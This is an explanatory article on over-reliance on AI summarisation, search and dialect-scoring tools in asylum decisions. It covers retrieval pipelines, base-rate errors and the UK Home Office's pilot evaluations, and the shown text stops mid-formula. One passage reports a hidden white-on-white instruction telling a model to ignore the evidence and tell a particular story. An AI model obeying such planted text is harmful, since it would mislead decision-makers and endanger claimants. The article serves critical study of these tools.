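# Over-reliance on automated country and case information in legal and administrative decisions

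## How country information and case files enter a decision

Country of origin information (COI) is researched, sourced information on conditions in the country a person has left. Officials and judges use it to decide claims for protection. They read it alongside a case file, which holds the forms, interview records and documents about one applicant. Both are long, and people now use software for part of the reading. *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026), by ACCORD, the country research unit of the Austrian Red Cross, reports that country researchers and asylum officials already use ChatGPT, Copilot and similar products to look up country conditions. Some authorities have also built their own tools.

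Over-reliance means acting on an automated output that is wrong or incomplete when a reasonable check would have revealed the problem. In an asylum case, this can lead a government to send someone back to the people they fled. Asylum is the main example here because the tools, evidence and legal argument are most developed in that area.

### What a claimant has to show

In an invented example, Yusuf, a farmer from a valley in the north of his country, reaches the UK in 2026 and claims asylum. At his interview he explains, through an interpreter, that he refused to pay the water committee. Two men from the committee came to his house at night with rifles and told him he would not live to see the harvest. He hid with a cousin in the capital for a month and then left. He has an identity card and no other papers.

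Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is a person outside their own country who has a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot or, because of that fear, will not turn to that country for protection. A feud over money, however frightening, would not make Yusuf a refugee unless one of those reasons lay behind it. If none did, he might still qualify for protection on human rights grounds.

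The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-004745* (2026), which decided an appeal by a claimant known as DS, sets out the current UK test. For claims made since 28 June 2022, the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 divides the assessment into two stages. At stage one, the official asks whether it is more likely than not that Yusuf has a characteristic that could make him fear persecution for a Convention reason, or that his persecutors attribute one to him, and that he does fear such persecution. At stage two, the official asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood that he would face persecution in his home country and that the state would fail to protect him. The official must also consider whether he could live safely in another part of the country.

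The stage-two threshold is deliberately low. In *Sivakumaran* (1988), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a reasonable degree of likelihood of persecution is enough. It adopted Lord Diplock's reasoning in *Fernandez* (1971), an extradition case. He had set the test below "more likely than not" because a mistake would be so grave, and he saw no significant difference between "a reasonable chance" and "a serious possibility". So an official who thinks Yusuf would probably be safe may still have to grant him asylum.

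An official might be certain of some of what Yusuf says, think other parts probably true, and give a little credence to the rest without thinking it probable. An ordinary civil court would disregard that weaker material, but in *Karanakaran* (2000), the leading UK authority, the Court of Appeal held that an official assessing future risk need not exclude it. The Home Office and the Upper Tribunal disagree on how far the 2022 Act preserves this rule. The Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023) instructs officials to accept only material elements of the account that are more likely than not to be true. The Upper Tribunal held in August 2026 that the Act does not require a fact-by-fact test of that kind. Only the characteristic and the fear have to meet the higher standard, and the official decides each by weighing all the evidence together. On that reading,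 an official who half-believes the story of the night visit should still give it some weight.

### What the official reads

Yusuf's case file will contain the record of a short screening interview, a questionnaire, the transcript of his main interview, anything he wrote in an earlier visa application, any medical or language reports, and sometimes the immigration files of relatives. The Home Office advises that his own spoken account is usually the most important evidence, and often the only substantive evidence specific to him.

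COI gives background on a country's laws and how the authorities apply them, and on its security, politics, health care and social attitudes. EASO's *Practical guide on the use of country of origin information* (2020), which the EU's asylum support office wrote for case officers, limits the term to information from sources with no stake in the individual claim. Yusuf's identity card and a letter from his cousin are therefore not COI. Many governments run their own research units, including Landinfo in Norway, Cedoca in Belgium and the Country Policy and Information Team in the UK Home Office. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the EU's asylum agency and charities such as Asylos also produce reports.

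Officials, judges and lawyers all use this material, but how much research officials do themselves varies a lot by country. ACCORD describes some systems in which officials may consider only what the national unit has prepared, and others in which they do their own searches and consult the unit only when they have to. Appeal judges have to check the information again because conditions in a country can change between the refusal and the appeal. Ireland's International Protection Appeals Tribunal (2024) expects its members to take account of such changes.

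The official first uses COI to prepare for Yusuf's interview. The Home Office's *Asylum interviews* (2025) requires the interviewer to read the file and the relevant country notes and prepare "broad lines of enquiry". EASO warns that an official who does not know which abuses occur in a country may overlook or misread the facts that matter, particularly since some applicants cannot explain their problem clearly. In *Regular procedure*, a guide to the UK asylum process, Lenegan (2026) reports a UNHCR audit in which the full basis of the claim was still unclear after 19 of 60 interviews. In many of these cases, the Home Office decided the claim without a further interview.

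Then the official checks the account against COI, sometimes during a break in the interview, while Yusuf is still there to answer. Reports that match his account support it, and the official can ask him about any apparent contradiction. It is harder to know what to do when the reports don't cover the point. EASO's rule is that a lack of COI does not show that an event never happened. Last, the official uses COI to judge the risk on return: how militias in the north treat people like Yusuf, whether the police would step in, and whether he could live in the capital.

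The standard UK document for country information is the country policy and information note (CPIN), which combines COI with guidance on how to treat common types of claim. The guidance is a policy judgement based on the evidence, and EASO tells officials not to cite such judgements as COI. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* (2026) describes the notes' limits. They mainly cover countries with many applicants and grounds that come up often. Researchers update each note about every two years and include nothing later than its cut-off date. The conclusions about risk hold "in general", meaning mostly or typically. A CPIN can therefore list incidents serious enough to count as persecution and still conclude that a group faces no general risk, because the incidents are rare or confined to particular circumstances. Officials must apply that assessment to the facts of each case, and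 may reach a different result where those facts justify one.

Home Office researchers may also use AI to help draft the notes, which a human editor then reviews. An official who reads a CPIN through a summarising tool may therefore be reading text that has been machine-processed twice.

The tribunal's counterpart to CPINs is country guidance, which consists of decisions on the risk to broad groups of claimants. Officials and judges must follow these decisions unless a later decision has replaced them, they conflict with binding authority, or very strong grounds, backed by cogent evidence, justify departing from them.

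### What counts as good country information

Researchers broadly agree on the standards. *COI Quality Standards according to the ACCORD Training Manual* groups them under four headings:

- Relevance. The research question has to come from refugee and human rights law or from what the applicant said. For Yusuf, a relevant question is who controls the water committee in his valley. The national law on irrigation is probably beside the point.
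- Reliability and balance. The researcher weighs each source's mandate, methods, motives and political setting, and consults several kinds of source, since each sees only part of the picture.
- Accuracy and currency. The information has to be correct and valid on the day of the decision, which takes cross-checking.
- Transparency and traceability. A reader can follow every piece of information back to where it came from and check that its meaning has survived.

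Cross-checking is difficult because several reports that agree may all rest on one newspaper article. Home Office researchers call this "false corroboration". Secondary sources can also cite each other in a circle.

The four standards rest on a rule that whoever researches the country must do so without favouring an outcome. ACCORD therefore separates research from both deciding a claim and arguing one. A search for material to support a refusal already drafted is not COI research in this sense, even if every quotation is accurate. Practice falls short of this rule, and Aggarwal and Floridi, in *Towards the Ethical Publication of Country of Origin Information*, describe both governments and claimants "cherry-picking" reports, with claimants at a disadvantage because they usually have access to fewer of them. Their example of a politicised report is one on Eritrea by the Danish Immigration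 Service. The Danish authorities relied on it in 2014 to suspend decisions on Eritrean claims, and later reversed course.

### A fact the national report misses

Suppose the CPIN on Yusuf's country correctly describes water committees in the north as elected groups of farmers who share out irrigation and collect a small fee. To someone who has read that description, his story looks like a quarrel over a water bill. It seems odd that anyone would threaten to kill him over it, and any such threat would seem to have nothing to do with politics.

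In Yusuf's valley, people say "the water committee" when they mean the militia, because naming the militia aloud is dangerous. A militia commander allied with the governing party took over the committee some years ago and filled it with his own men. The fee pays for the militia's upkeep, and the commander treats anyone who refuses to pay as a supporter of the opposition. Yusuf has described persecution for a political opinion that others attribute to him, but it does not occur to him to explain his words, which everyone at home would understand.

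That fact changes nearly every answer. It gives the threat a Convention reason and explains the rifles. The police are unlikely to protect him from the government's ally, and the capital may not be safe either.

Contextual knowledge is knowledge of a place, group or person that general reports do not contain, such as local power relations or how a village uses a word. The CPIN in this example is not wrong, and better drafting might not have helped. Home Office researchers look for local "flashpoints" when they analyse reports of violence, but they can find only those that somebody has reported, and people in the valley are afraid to talk.

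An official could still find out the truth by asking Yusuf who sits on the committee and what happens to people who do not pay. His lawyer might find an expert on the region. The official could also send a question to the Home Office's country researchers, but only if she judged the answer likely to be crucial and a senior colleague agreed. Each of these steps depends on somebody suspecting that an ordinary-looking phrase does not have its usual meaning.

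Officials have little time for suspicions like that. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that Home Office managers had pursued productivity targets with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality, and that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. Lenegan reports that judges allowed 39.5% of the asylum appeals they decided in 2025. Unaided officials do not set a very high standard, which is part of the case for giving them better tools.

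### Software that decides, recommends or informs

Software could enter Yusuf's case in three ways. It could decide the case, reading the file and issuing a refusal that no official has considered. It could recommend a decision, showing an official the word "refuse" and leaving her to sign or overrule it. Or it could only inform her, by giving her half a page on the claimant's fear of reprisals after a dispute over irrigation fees, with the CPIN's paragraph on water committees attached.

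The main subject here is information tools, meaning software that finds, summarises or scores material for the decision-maker (the official, tribunal member or judge who is legally responsible) but does not issue the decision. The Home Office's tools for summarising interviews and searching country notes are examples.

Software that only informs a decision can still shape it. An official who starts from the half-page about irrigation fees begins with a fixed view of what kind of case this is, and may never ask who runs the committee. The legal boundary between informing and deciding is also uncertain, as ACCORD finds it unclear when software counts as merely "preparatory" under the EU's AI Act.

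Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants. It is only one cause of over-reliance, since an official with ten minutes per file may skip the check even if she doesn't trust the tool. Over-reliance can lead to commission errors and omission errors. The official makes a commission error if she follows a wrong output despite available evidence against it, such as by adopting the "irrigation dispute" label when the transcript on her desk mentions armed men at night. She makes an omission error if the summary leaves out the night visit and she never learns of it.

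A human in the loop is a person who stands between the automated output and the decision. The term does not specify what that person must do, so it includes an official who signs whatever appears on the screen. ACCORD asks for more than this, calling for human verification "adequate to the risk involved". Meaningful human involvement is a still stricter standard that requires review by a person with the authority, competence, time and information to reach a different result.

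Other public decisions also involve comparing an individual file with general material. A visa officer considers an applicant's file alongside information about a country, and the Home Office allows any official assessing country conditions for an immigration decision to use a CPIN. A benefits official compares a claimant's medical records with general guidance on a condition, and a judge compares a bundle of evidence with earlier cases. Each could work from a summary of the file, of the general material, or of both.

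## How the tools produce what the decision-maker reads, and where they go wrong

Tools that answer questions from a collection of documents usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages from the collection and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model is software that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Without documents, it can only draw on patterns in its training text, which may be old or wrong. RAG supplies it with current reports, and the operator can add new ones without retraining the model. *Enhancing Country of Origin Information Research with AI*, by Hallmann, Borchers and colleagues, describes the design for ACUTE, a project in which ACCORD and the Austrian asylum office's research unit are developing standards for AI in country research.

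Suppose the official handling Yusuf's claim asks such a tool who runs the water committees in the north and what happens to farmers who do not pay. Suppose also that, this time, a local radio station has published a short, accurate article in the regional language about the commander who took over the committee in Yusuf's valley and whose men collect the fee with rifles. The CPIN still describes the committees as elected groups of farmers, so a lot depends on whether the article reaches the official.

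### What the tools offer

An official searching by hand would probably never find the article, and she couldn't read it if she did. In *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence's Potential in COI Research*, published by UNHCR, Kanoulas (2025) counts access to local-language sources among the main benefits of language models. A model can also compare local news with international reports, identify conflicting accounts of an event, and flag outdated sources. It can reduce a 50-page report to the part on human rights, arrange names and dates into a timeline, or transcribe a recorded interview. Kanoulas argues from what such models can do in general and reports no trial on country research, so the paper gives good reasons to test the tools but no evidence yet that they work for this purpose.

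Some authorities are adopting AI tools without waiting for that evidence. Adensamer and Jung report in *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Austrian asylum office uses Perplexity, Copilot and other commercial products in its country research. The office is also testing a chatbot connected to its own COI database. The Interior Ministry hopes the chatbot will make research "more effective and faster".

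### Filling the store and splitting the reports

Somebody has to choose the tool's documents before anyone can ask it a question. If the operator loads only government notes and the reports of large international organisations, the tool cannot find the radio article. The official cannot tell from the answer that the article is missing, because the tool can cite only the documents in its store.

The documents in the store also go out of date. Hallmann and colleagues warn that the store's operator must keep maintaining it as people add, revise and withdraw documents, and that many country documents lack basic labels such as a publication date. A 2019 report on irrigation, written before the commander took over, might match the official's question better than anything published since. The program will then rank the old report first unless its designers have made it take dates into account.

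The program next splits each document into passages, often called chunks. Common starting sizes are 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Neighbouring passages usually overlap by 10% to 20% so that less context is lost where the text is cut. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence.

The typical fault here is separating a qualification from its claim. The CPIN might state that farmers in the north face no general risk from the committees, then add a paragraph later that the position differs where armed groups control the water. If the text is split between the two statements, the program may fetch only the first, and the official then reads an unqualified assurance that its author never gave. Splitting at headings and paragraphs or grouping sentences by meaning reduces the problem, but Hallmann and colleagues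 find no method that suits every kind of document. They advise operators to try several on their own material.

### Finding the passages

An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Current models commonly use 1,024 to 3,072 numbers. The same model converts the official's question. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even when they share few words. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, a student consultancy report for ACCORD by Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, gives the example of a search for "at risk groups" that also finds documents about "vulnerable groups", which a keyword search would miss.

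The program then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. A standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and the passage's vector $p$:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, with no measured similarity.

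A simplified example, with three numbers per text, shows how the radio article could rank below the CPIN's paragraph on committees. The numbers represent how much a text concerns irrigation, fees and armed men, though real vectors have no such readable labels. The official's question is (2, 2, 0), the CPIN paragraph is (3, 2, 0) and the radio article is (1, 1, 3). The CPIN paragraph scores 0.98 and the article 0.43. The article ranks lower because it is mostly about armed men, which is also why it matters to Yusuf's claim. An official who does not yet suspect a militia will not ask about one, so the article scores poorly on a formula that measures how closely a passage resembles the question.

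The language that made the local article valuable puts it at a further disadvantage. Hallmann and colleagues note that embedding models generally perform less well in languages with fewer speakers online or less documentation, and on specialist vocabulary that was rare in their training text. A model is also likely to place "water committee" close to irrigation, because that is what the phrase means nearly everywhere else.

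The program passes only the top few passages to the language model. If it passes five, and the store holds a dozen on elected committees, an article ranked ninth won't reach the model. Passing fifty would include it, but language models tend to give less weight to material in the middle of a long input than at either end, a fault engineers call "lost in the middle".

Designers have several ways to improve the search:

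- A second model can re-rank the passages after the initial search.
- The tool can grade what it has found and, if the results look poor, reword the question and search again.
- The designers can store relationships as well as text, so that a search for the committee leads to the commander and from him to the governing party. This only helps if the program extracted those links correctly in the first place.
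- A model can draft a hypothetical answer and use that for the search, since an answer often resembles the relevant documents more closely than a question does.

The last method could easily backfire for Yusuf. A model with no information about the valley would probably draft an answer about elected farmers, and the program would then search for similar passages. More generally, Hallmann and colleagues warn that the added stages introduce their own ranking errors, which become "silent errors" when nobody notices them.

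### Writing the answer

The language model receives the question, the selected passages and instructions, such as to use only those passages and cite them. This makes invention less likely, but the model may still misread a passage, join two that concern different places, or add a plausible detail that appears in none of the passages. Kanoulas gives three hypothetical examples: a made-up peace treaty in a section on recent events, a quotation from a nonexistent official, and a summary that exaggerates the figures in a foreign-language article.

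A summary can also distort its source more subtly. The model might reduce the radio article to "some disputes over fees have been reported", which is defensible word for word but leaves out the rifles and the commander. Translation can cause similar distortion before the text is summarised. One organisation that Edwards and colleagues interviewed found that machine translation can strip out cultural nuance, and Adensamer and Jung point out that nobody may notice a mistake if the people involved share no language in which to check it.

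Often the passage is itself a summary. ACCORD runs ecoi.net, a large public database of country information. Edwards and colleagues report that ACCORD uses a customised version of ChatGPT to draft the short English and German descriptions of documents in the database. Staff check the drafts, and have found and corrected invented details. If a RAG tool stored those descriptions instead of the full documents, its answers would be summaries of summaries. So is a tool's summary of a CPIN. At each stage, a writer or a model can drop a qualifier such as "according to one source" or "in one valley", and the text will look just as complete without it.

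A document may also contain instructions that a model can read but a person cannot see. Kanoulas describes a file with white text on a white page, containing instructions to ignore the evidence and tell a particular story. The same question may also produce different answers. Hallmann and colleagues explain that small variations remain even at the setting that minimises randomness. An appeal judge who repeats the official's query might therefore get a different answer, and would need a saved copy to be sure of seeing what the official saw.

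### How often a fact gets through

The losses add up faster than the individual steps suggest. In this illustrative calculation, with invented figures, a decisive local fact is in the document store with probability 0.8. If it is there, the program retrieves it with probability 0.85. If the program retrieves it, it survives the summary with probability 0.9. The chance that it reaches the reader is

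$$0.8 \times 0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.612,$$

or about 61%. No single step looks alarming, yet nearly four facts in ten go missing.

In 1,000 cases that each depend on one such fact, the store lacks 200 of the facts, the search misses another 120, and the summary drops 68, leaving 612 that reach the decision-maker. A perfect summary would raise that total only to 680. The easiest safeguard to build compares the answer with the retrieved passages, so it could catch at most the 68 facts lost in the summary and none of the other 320.

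If the documents in the store are themselves summaries, and each kept the fact with probability 0.9, the figure falls to about 55%.

To judge the tool, the 61% figure has to be compared with what an official would have found without it. With little time and no knowledge of the regional language, she might find the fact far less often on her own. But if she used to read the whole CPIN and now reads four sentences, she may see the radio article and miss the paragraph on armed groups.

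### Why omissions are harder to see than inventions

An official can check an invented statement against its source. If the answer mentions a peace treaty that never existed, she can open the source and find no treaty there. She may not bother, but the check takes a minute or two.

Information that the tool omits has no citation for the official to check. Suppose the tool returns four sentences about elected committees, each with an accurate citation. The official opens all four sources and finds that every sentence is correct, but she still doesn't know about the militia. To discover the gap, she would have to search the store again with different words or look outside it, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Accurate citations may even reassure her that the search was thorough, though they only show that the tool accurately reported what it found.

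The fault becomes more dangerous when the tool's answer is that it found no reports of violence by water committees. That could mean that reliable researchers looked and found none, that nobody has looked, that the operator never loaded the right source, or that the search ranked that source too low to be used. EASO's rule that missing information does not disprove an event was written for human researchers, who know where they searched, whereas someone reading a generated answer usually doesn't know what was searched.

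Omissions are also harder to measure than invented claims. A tester can count invented claims using only the answer and its sources, but counting omissions requires a list of what a good answer should have contained, which only an expert who has researched the question independently can write.

### Measured error rates

Published figures for country-information tools are scarce, partly because the tools are hard to test. Hallmann and colleagues write that systematic test sets in law and migration often do not exist or are difficult to create. Many questions have no single correct answer, answers change with events and court decisions, and real case files contain personal data that testers cannot freely share. They recommend combining automated tests with expert review, and testing the search separately from the answer, because a model can find the right passages and still misinterpret them.

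The evidence on country research is thin. Edwards and colleagues show that ACCORD's draft descriptions contained invented details, but do not report how often. Adensamer and Jung write that leading commercial models have given false information in "up to 80 percent of answers". That figure is a worst case from research on general-purpose models, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a tool that searches a curated COI database. The UK Home Office has at least published an evaluation of its own pilots.

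Legal research tools have had more scrutiny. In the best-known test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to commercial products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies had promoted RAG as a remedy for invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database, so RAG helped, but much less than the marketing had implied.

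Those rates describe products built on the language models of 2024, so they should not be quoted as the error rate of a tool on sale today. Models can now take in much more text. Hallmann and colleagues list a limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and one million for the much newer Claude Opus 4.7. A current tool could therefore process several whole reports where an older one processed only a few passages, which would prevent some of the splitting and ranking faults. Newer designs can also evaluate their own search results and search again.

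How far this has reduced errors in asylum work is an empirical question, but even a better model would not eliminate them all, because it cannot retrieve an article that nobody put in the store. Country research is also harder to test than case law in one respect, because nobody has a complete record of what happened in Yusuf's valley. A legal database can aim to hold every judgment of a given court, so a tester can establish what the tool should have found.

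### Tools that return a score

Some information tools give the official a number or a label instead of text. The best-documented one in asylum work is DIAS, the dialect recognition system that Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used since 2017. Beck describes it in *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). DIAS is meant to give an early indication of where an applicant comes from when identity documents are missing or suspect. Only Germany actively uses such a system, though Austria has plans for one.

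When the applicant files the claim, a BAMF employee calls an internal number and the applicant describes a picture over the phone for two to three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of five major Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Levantine, Egyptian, Iraqi and Gulf) and of Dari and Farsi. It returns probabilities, such as 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The official compares this result with the applicant's stated origin.

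*Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German federal government's November 2023 answer to questions from members of parliament, gives official figures on use and accuracy. BAMF ran the software 29,632 times in 2022 and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. The result did not support the applicant's account in 22% of cases in 2022 and 19% in early 2023, although the government warns that staff recorded these figures by hand and that they have limited reliability. The recognition rate for Arabic dialects rose from about 80% in 2017 to about 87% in 2023. Beck reports a more recent BAMF figure of up to 85%.

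These recognition rates come from tests of the software, not from asylum cases in which someone later established the truth. The government, when asked how often the software had been wrong in practice, replied that no such error rate existed because the result was only an indication. An outside evaluation took place in 2024, but according to Beck its results remain unpublished.

Real applicants may be harder to classify than test recordings. Someone from a border region may speak a mixture of dialects, and someone who has spent years in other countries may have picked up features of their speech. Linguists also note that people adjust their speech to their listener, as Liontou writes in *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures. Quo Vadis?*. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* reports that Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplies most of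 BAMF's training data, was sceptical about training a machine to tell spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto apart, though he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages. BAMF stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

### How often a flag is right

Even if the software performed as well on applicants as in the tests, most of its flags, meaning results that contradict an applicant's stated origin, could still be wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 applicants give a false origin and that the software is right 85% of the time for honest and dishonest applicants alike. It would flag about 43 of the 50 dishonest applicants and about 143 of the 950 honest ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

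Of the 50 applicants who give a false origin, the software flags 42.5 on average. Of the 950 who tell the truth, it wrongly flags 15%, or 142.5. That makes 185 flags in total, and the share of them that are right is

$$\frac{42.5}{42.5+142.5}\approx 0.23.$$

So only about 23% of flags point to a false origin, and the other 77% fall on people who told the truth. This is known as the base-rate problem. When few people do what a test looks for, even a small error rate among the rest can produce more false alarms than correct flags. An official who hears "85% accurate" may well assume that a flagged applicant is 85% likely to be lying.

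The answer depends heavily on how many applicants really do give a false origin:

| Share giving a false origin | Flags per 1,000 applicants | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 164 | 10% |
| 5% | 185 | 23% |
| 10% | 220 | 39% |
| 20% | 290 | 59% |

Nobody has published the share of applicants who misstate their origin. The nearest figures suggest that it may be low, but they measure other things. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that BAMF's searches of applicants' phones contradicted the stated identity in only about 3% of cases. That may be an underestimate, since 73% of searches in the first half of 2023 produced nothing usable. The Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026) reports that BAMF objected to 2.5% of the documents it checked in 2025. That figure is weak evidence about applicants without documents, whom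 the dialect software mostly concerns.

The 5% example produces flags for 18.5% of applicants, close to the 19% that BAMF recorded in early 2023. The match is suggestive at most, because the example treats the dialect recognition rate as the rate of correct flags, and the two can differ a lot. Levantine Arabic is spoken in both Syria and Lebanon, so a Lebanese applicant who claimed to be Syrian might not be flagged. If the software detects fewer false claims than the example assumes, an even smaller share of its flags is correct.

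The result still has some value. In the 5% example, a flag raises the probability of a false origin from 5% to a little under 25%, which is a sensible reason to ask more questions. The government argues that officials use the result this way, as one indication among many and as a guide to specific questions at the interview. If other, independent evidence had already raised the probability to 30%, a flag would raise it to about 71%.

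That argument depends heavily on the software's result being independent of the other evidence. A childhood near a border or a long journey through several countries can confuse the software and also make an applicant's story sound inconsistent. An official who treats these as two separate reasons for doubt is counting one cause twice. Beck adds that an applicant's own statements and dialect are often the only reliable information about origin, so there may be little else to weigh against the score. Beck also says that BAMF could not state precisely how the result affects the final decision.

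BAMF can commission a separate language report if serious doubts about nationality remain after the interview, but it does so only in exceptional cases. The German government told parliament that it keeps no count of these reports.

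## What the UK Home Office's asylum tools do and what has been measured

The UK Home Office runs two information tools in asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short document. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers questions about conditions in a country. The official deciding Yusuf's claim could therefore first read about both the night visit and the water committees in text written by a language model.

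### What goes in and what comes out

An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), ACS summarises the transcript so that officials can understand a case, or refresh their memory of it, more quickly. The pilot version did not show where in the transcript each statement in the summary came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. An official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for its source.

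An official types a question into APS's chat window, and the tool finds and summarises passages from CPINs and from the Home Office's responses to officials' earlier research requests. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objects in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that APS draws almost entirely on the Home Office's own documents. The radio article about Yusuf's valley could reach an official through APS only if a Home Office researcher had already found it and written it up.

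The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which the Home Office accesses through Microsoft's Azure service. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, which contains the instructions for what the model should put in a summary. It says that ACS doesn't learn from its users. Open Rights Group replies that the tool could still change if Microsoft updated the model or somebody edited the prompt, and that earlier accuracy tests would then no longer apply.

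Every asylum decision-maker has had access to APS since July 2025. In a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible promised ACS for the new year (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*), but it did not go live until 27 April 2026. The next day, Norris told MPs that officials must still read all the evidence and case notes about a claimant before deciding (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The Home Office says officials using APS also need to open the full CPIN or research response.

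Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, object that caseworkers have no duty to check the tools' output against the original material. This can be true even if caseworkers have to read the transcript, because they may not have to compare the summary with it. A caseworker could also read the transcript quite quickly once she thinks she knows what the case is about.

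### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office piloted the tools between May and December 2024, each in two decision-making units that happened to be available. In each pilot, one group of officials used the tool and a comparison group worked without it. Officials in both groups logged their own cases.

| | Case summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, then September–October | October–December |
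| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |

Officials with ACS spent 32% less time reviewing transcripts than the comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Officials with APS saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The two APS groups had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim, so easier cases probably don't explain the gap. Quicker or keener staff might explain it, since the Home Office doesn't report assigning people to the groups at random. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods.

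Home Office reviewers also checked a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. They upheld a similar share in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tools did not appear to make decisions better or worse. It did not publish how many decisions the reviewers checked, but even a check of every logged case would have been a fairly weak test. If reviewers had upheld about half the decisions in each ACS group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been

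$$1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5\left(\frac{1}{334}+\frac{1}{95}\right)}\approx 0.114,$$

or about 11 percentage points. The same sum for APS gives 9 points. A real fall of 10 points in the quality of decisions made with ACS would more likely than not have escaped notice, and the reviewers checked only a sample, so the true margin was wider.

A bigger problem with the ACS pilot is that technical specialists, the senior staff who check casework, screened every summary before officials saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The finding on decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that passed this screening. In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers once ACS was live. Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence, regular quality checks and plans for a feedback system,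 but did not mention a screening step.

The survey results on ACS also come from only 26 responses. Of those respondents, 77% said ACS helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Ministers and critics have both repeated the finding that 23%, or six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. A second ACS survey drew only six replies, and the Home Office left it out.

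APS users were happier with its accuracy. In the survey, 79% were confident that its answers represented the CPIN accurately, and 5% (two people) were not. Users also reported that 82% of their queries produced enough information and references. However, only 54% said they would keep using it, and some saw no benefit over searching the CPINs themselves. Three-quarters thought it needed further development, such as access to more sources. The Home Office replied that it had deliberately limited the tool to protect officials' autonomy and avoid over-reliance. This reasoning has some merit, because an official who knows that a tool covers only CPINs has a reason to look elsewhere, but the limit only helps if she has time to do so.

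### How the Home Office tested for over-reliance

The Home Office interviewed some officials to find out whether they relied too much on the tools. None of the 11 people interviewed about ACS felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. They also thought it could not have, because it did not replace any stage of the process. The Home Office gives less detail on the 10 APS interviews, saying that they "suggested" no reliance on the tool.

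Interviews can show whether staff find a tool confusing or feel pushed to use it, but they are a poor way to detect over-reliance, because an official can't report an influence she hasn't noticed. Suppose the summary of Yusuf's interview leaves out the night visit. The official skims the transcript expecting a quarrel over fees, overlooks the two men with rifles, and refuses the claim. Asked later, she would honestly say that the decision was her own. ACS users did tell the Home Office that the summary "orientated them to the basis of claim", which influences how they read everything else, though often helpfully.

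The screening further weakens the interviews as evidence. The specialists had already removed the summaries they judged wrong or incomplete, so even an official who trusted the remaining ones completely would have had few chances to be misled.

The interviews with 11 users can't rule out that the summaries influenced nearly a quarter of all users, even if everyone interviewed could tell whether they had been influenced. If the summaries had influenced 24% of users, the chance that 11 picked at random would all truthfully say "no" is $0.76^{11}$, or about 5%.

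A better test would plant errors in the summaries. The Home Office could take closed cases and have experienced caseworkers list the decisive facts in each. Testers would then prepare two summaries of every case, one sound and one with a known fault. In Yusuf's case, the faulty summary might omit the night visit, to test for omission errors, or state that nobody had threatened him, to test for commission errors. Testers would randomly assign officials to receive the transcript alone, with the sound summary, or with the faulty one, and count how often each group missed the decisive fact and how often that changed the result.

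The test needs all three groups because a tool can help in most cases and do damage in the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials miss the decisive fact in 20% of cases when they have only the transcript, in 15% with a sound summary and in 50% with a faulty one. If a share $f$ of summaries is faulty, officials with the tool miss the fact in

$$0.15(1-f)+0.50f$$

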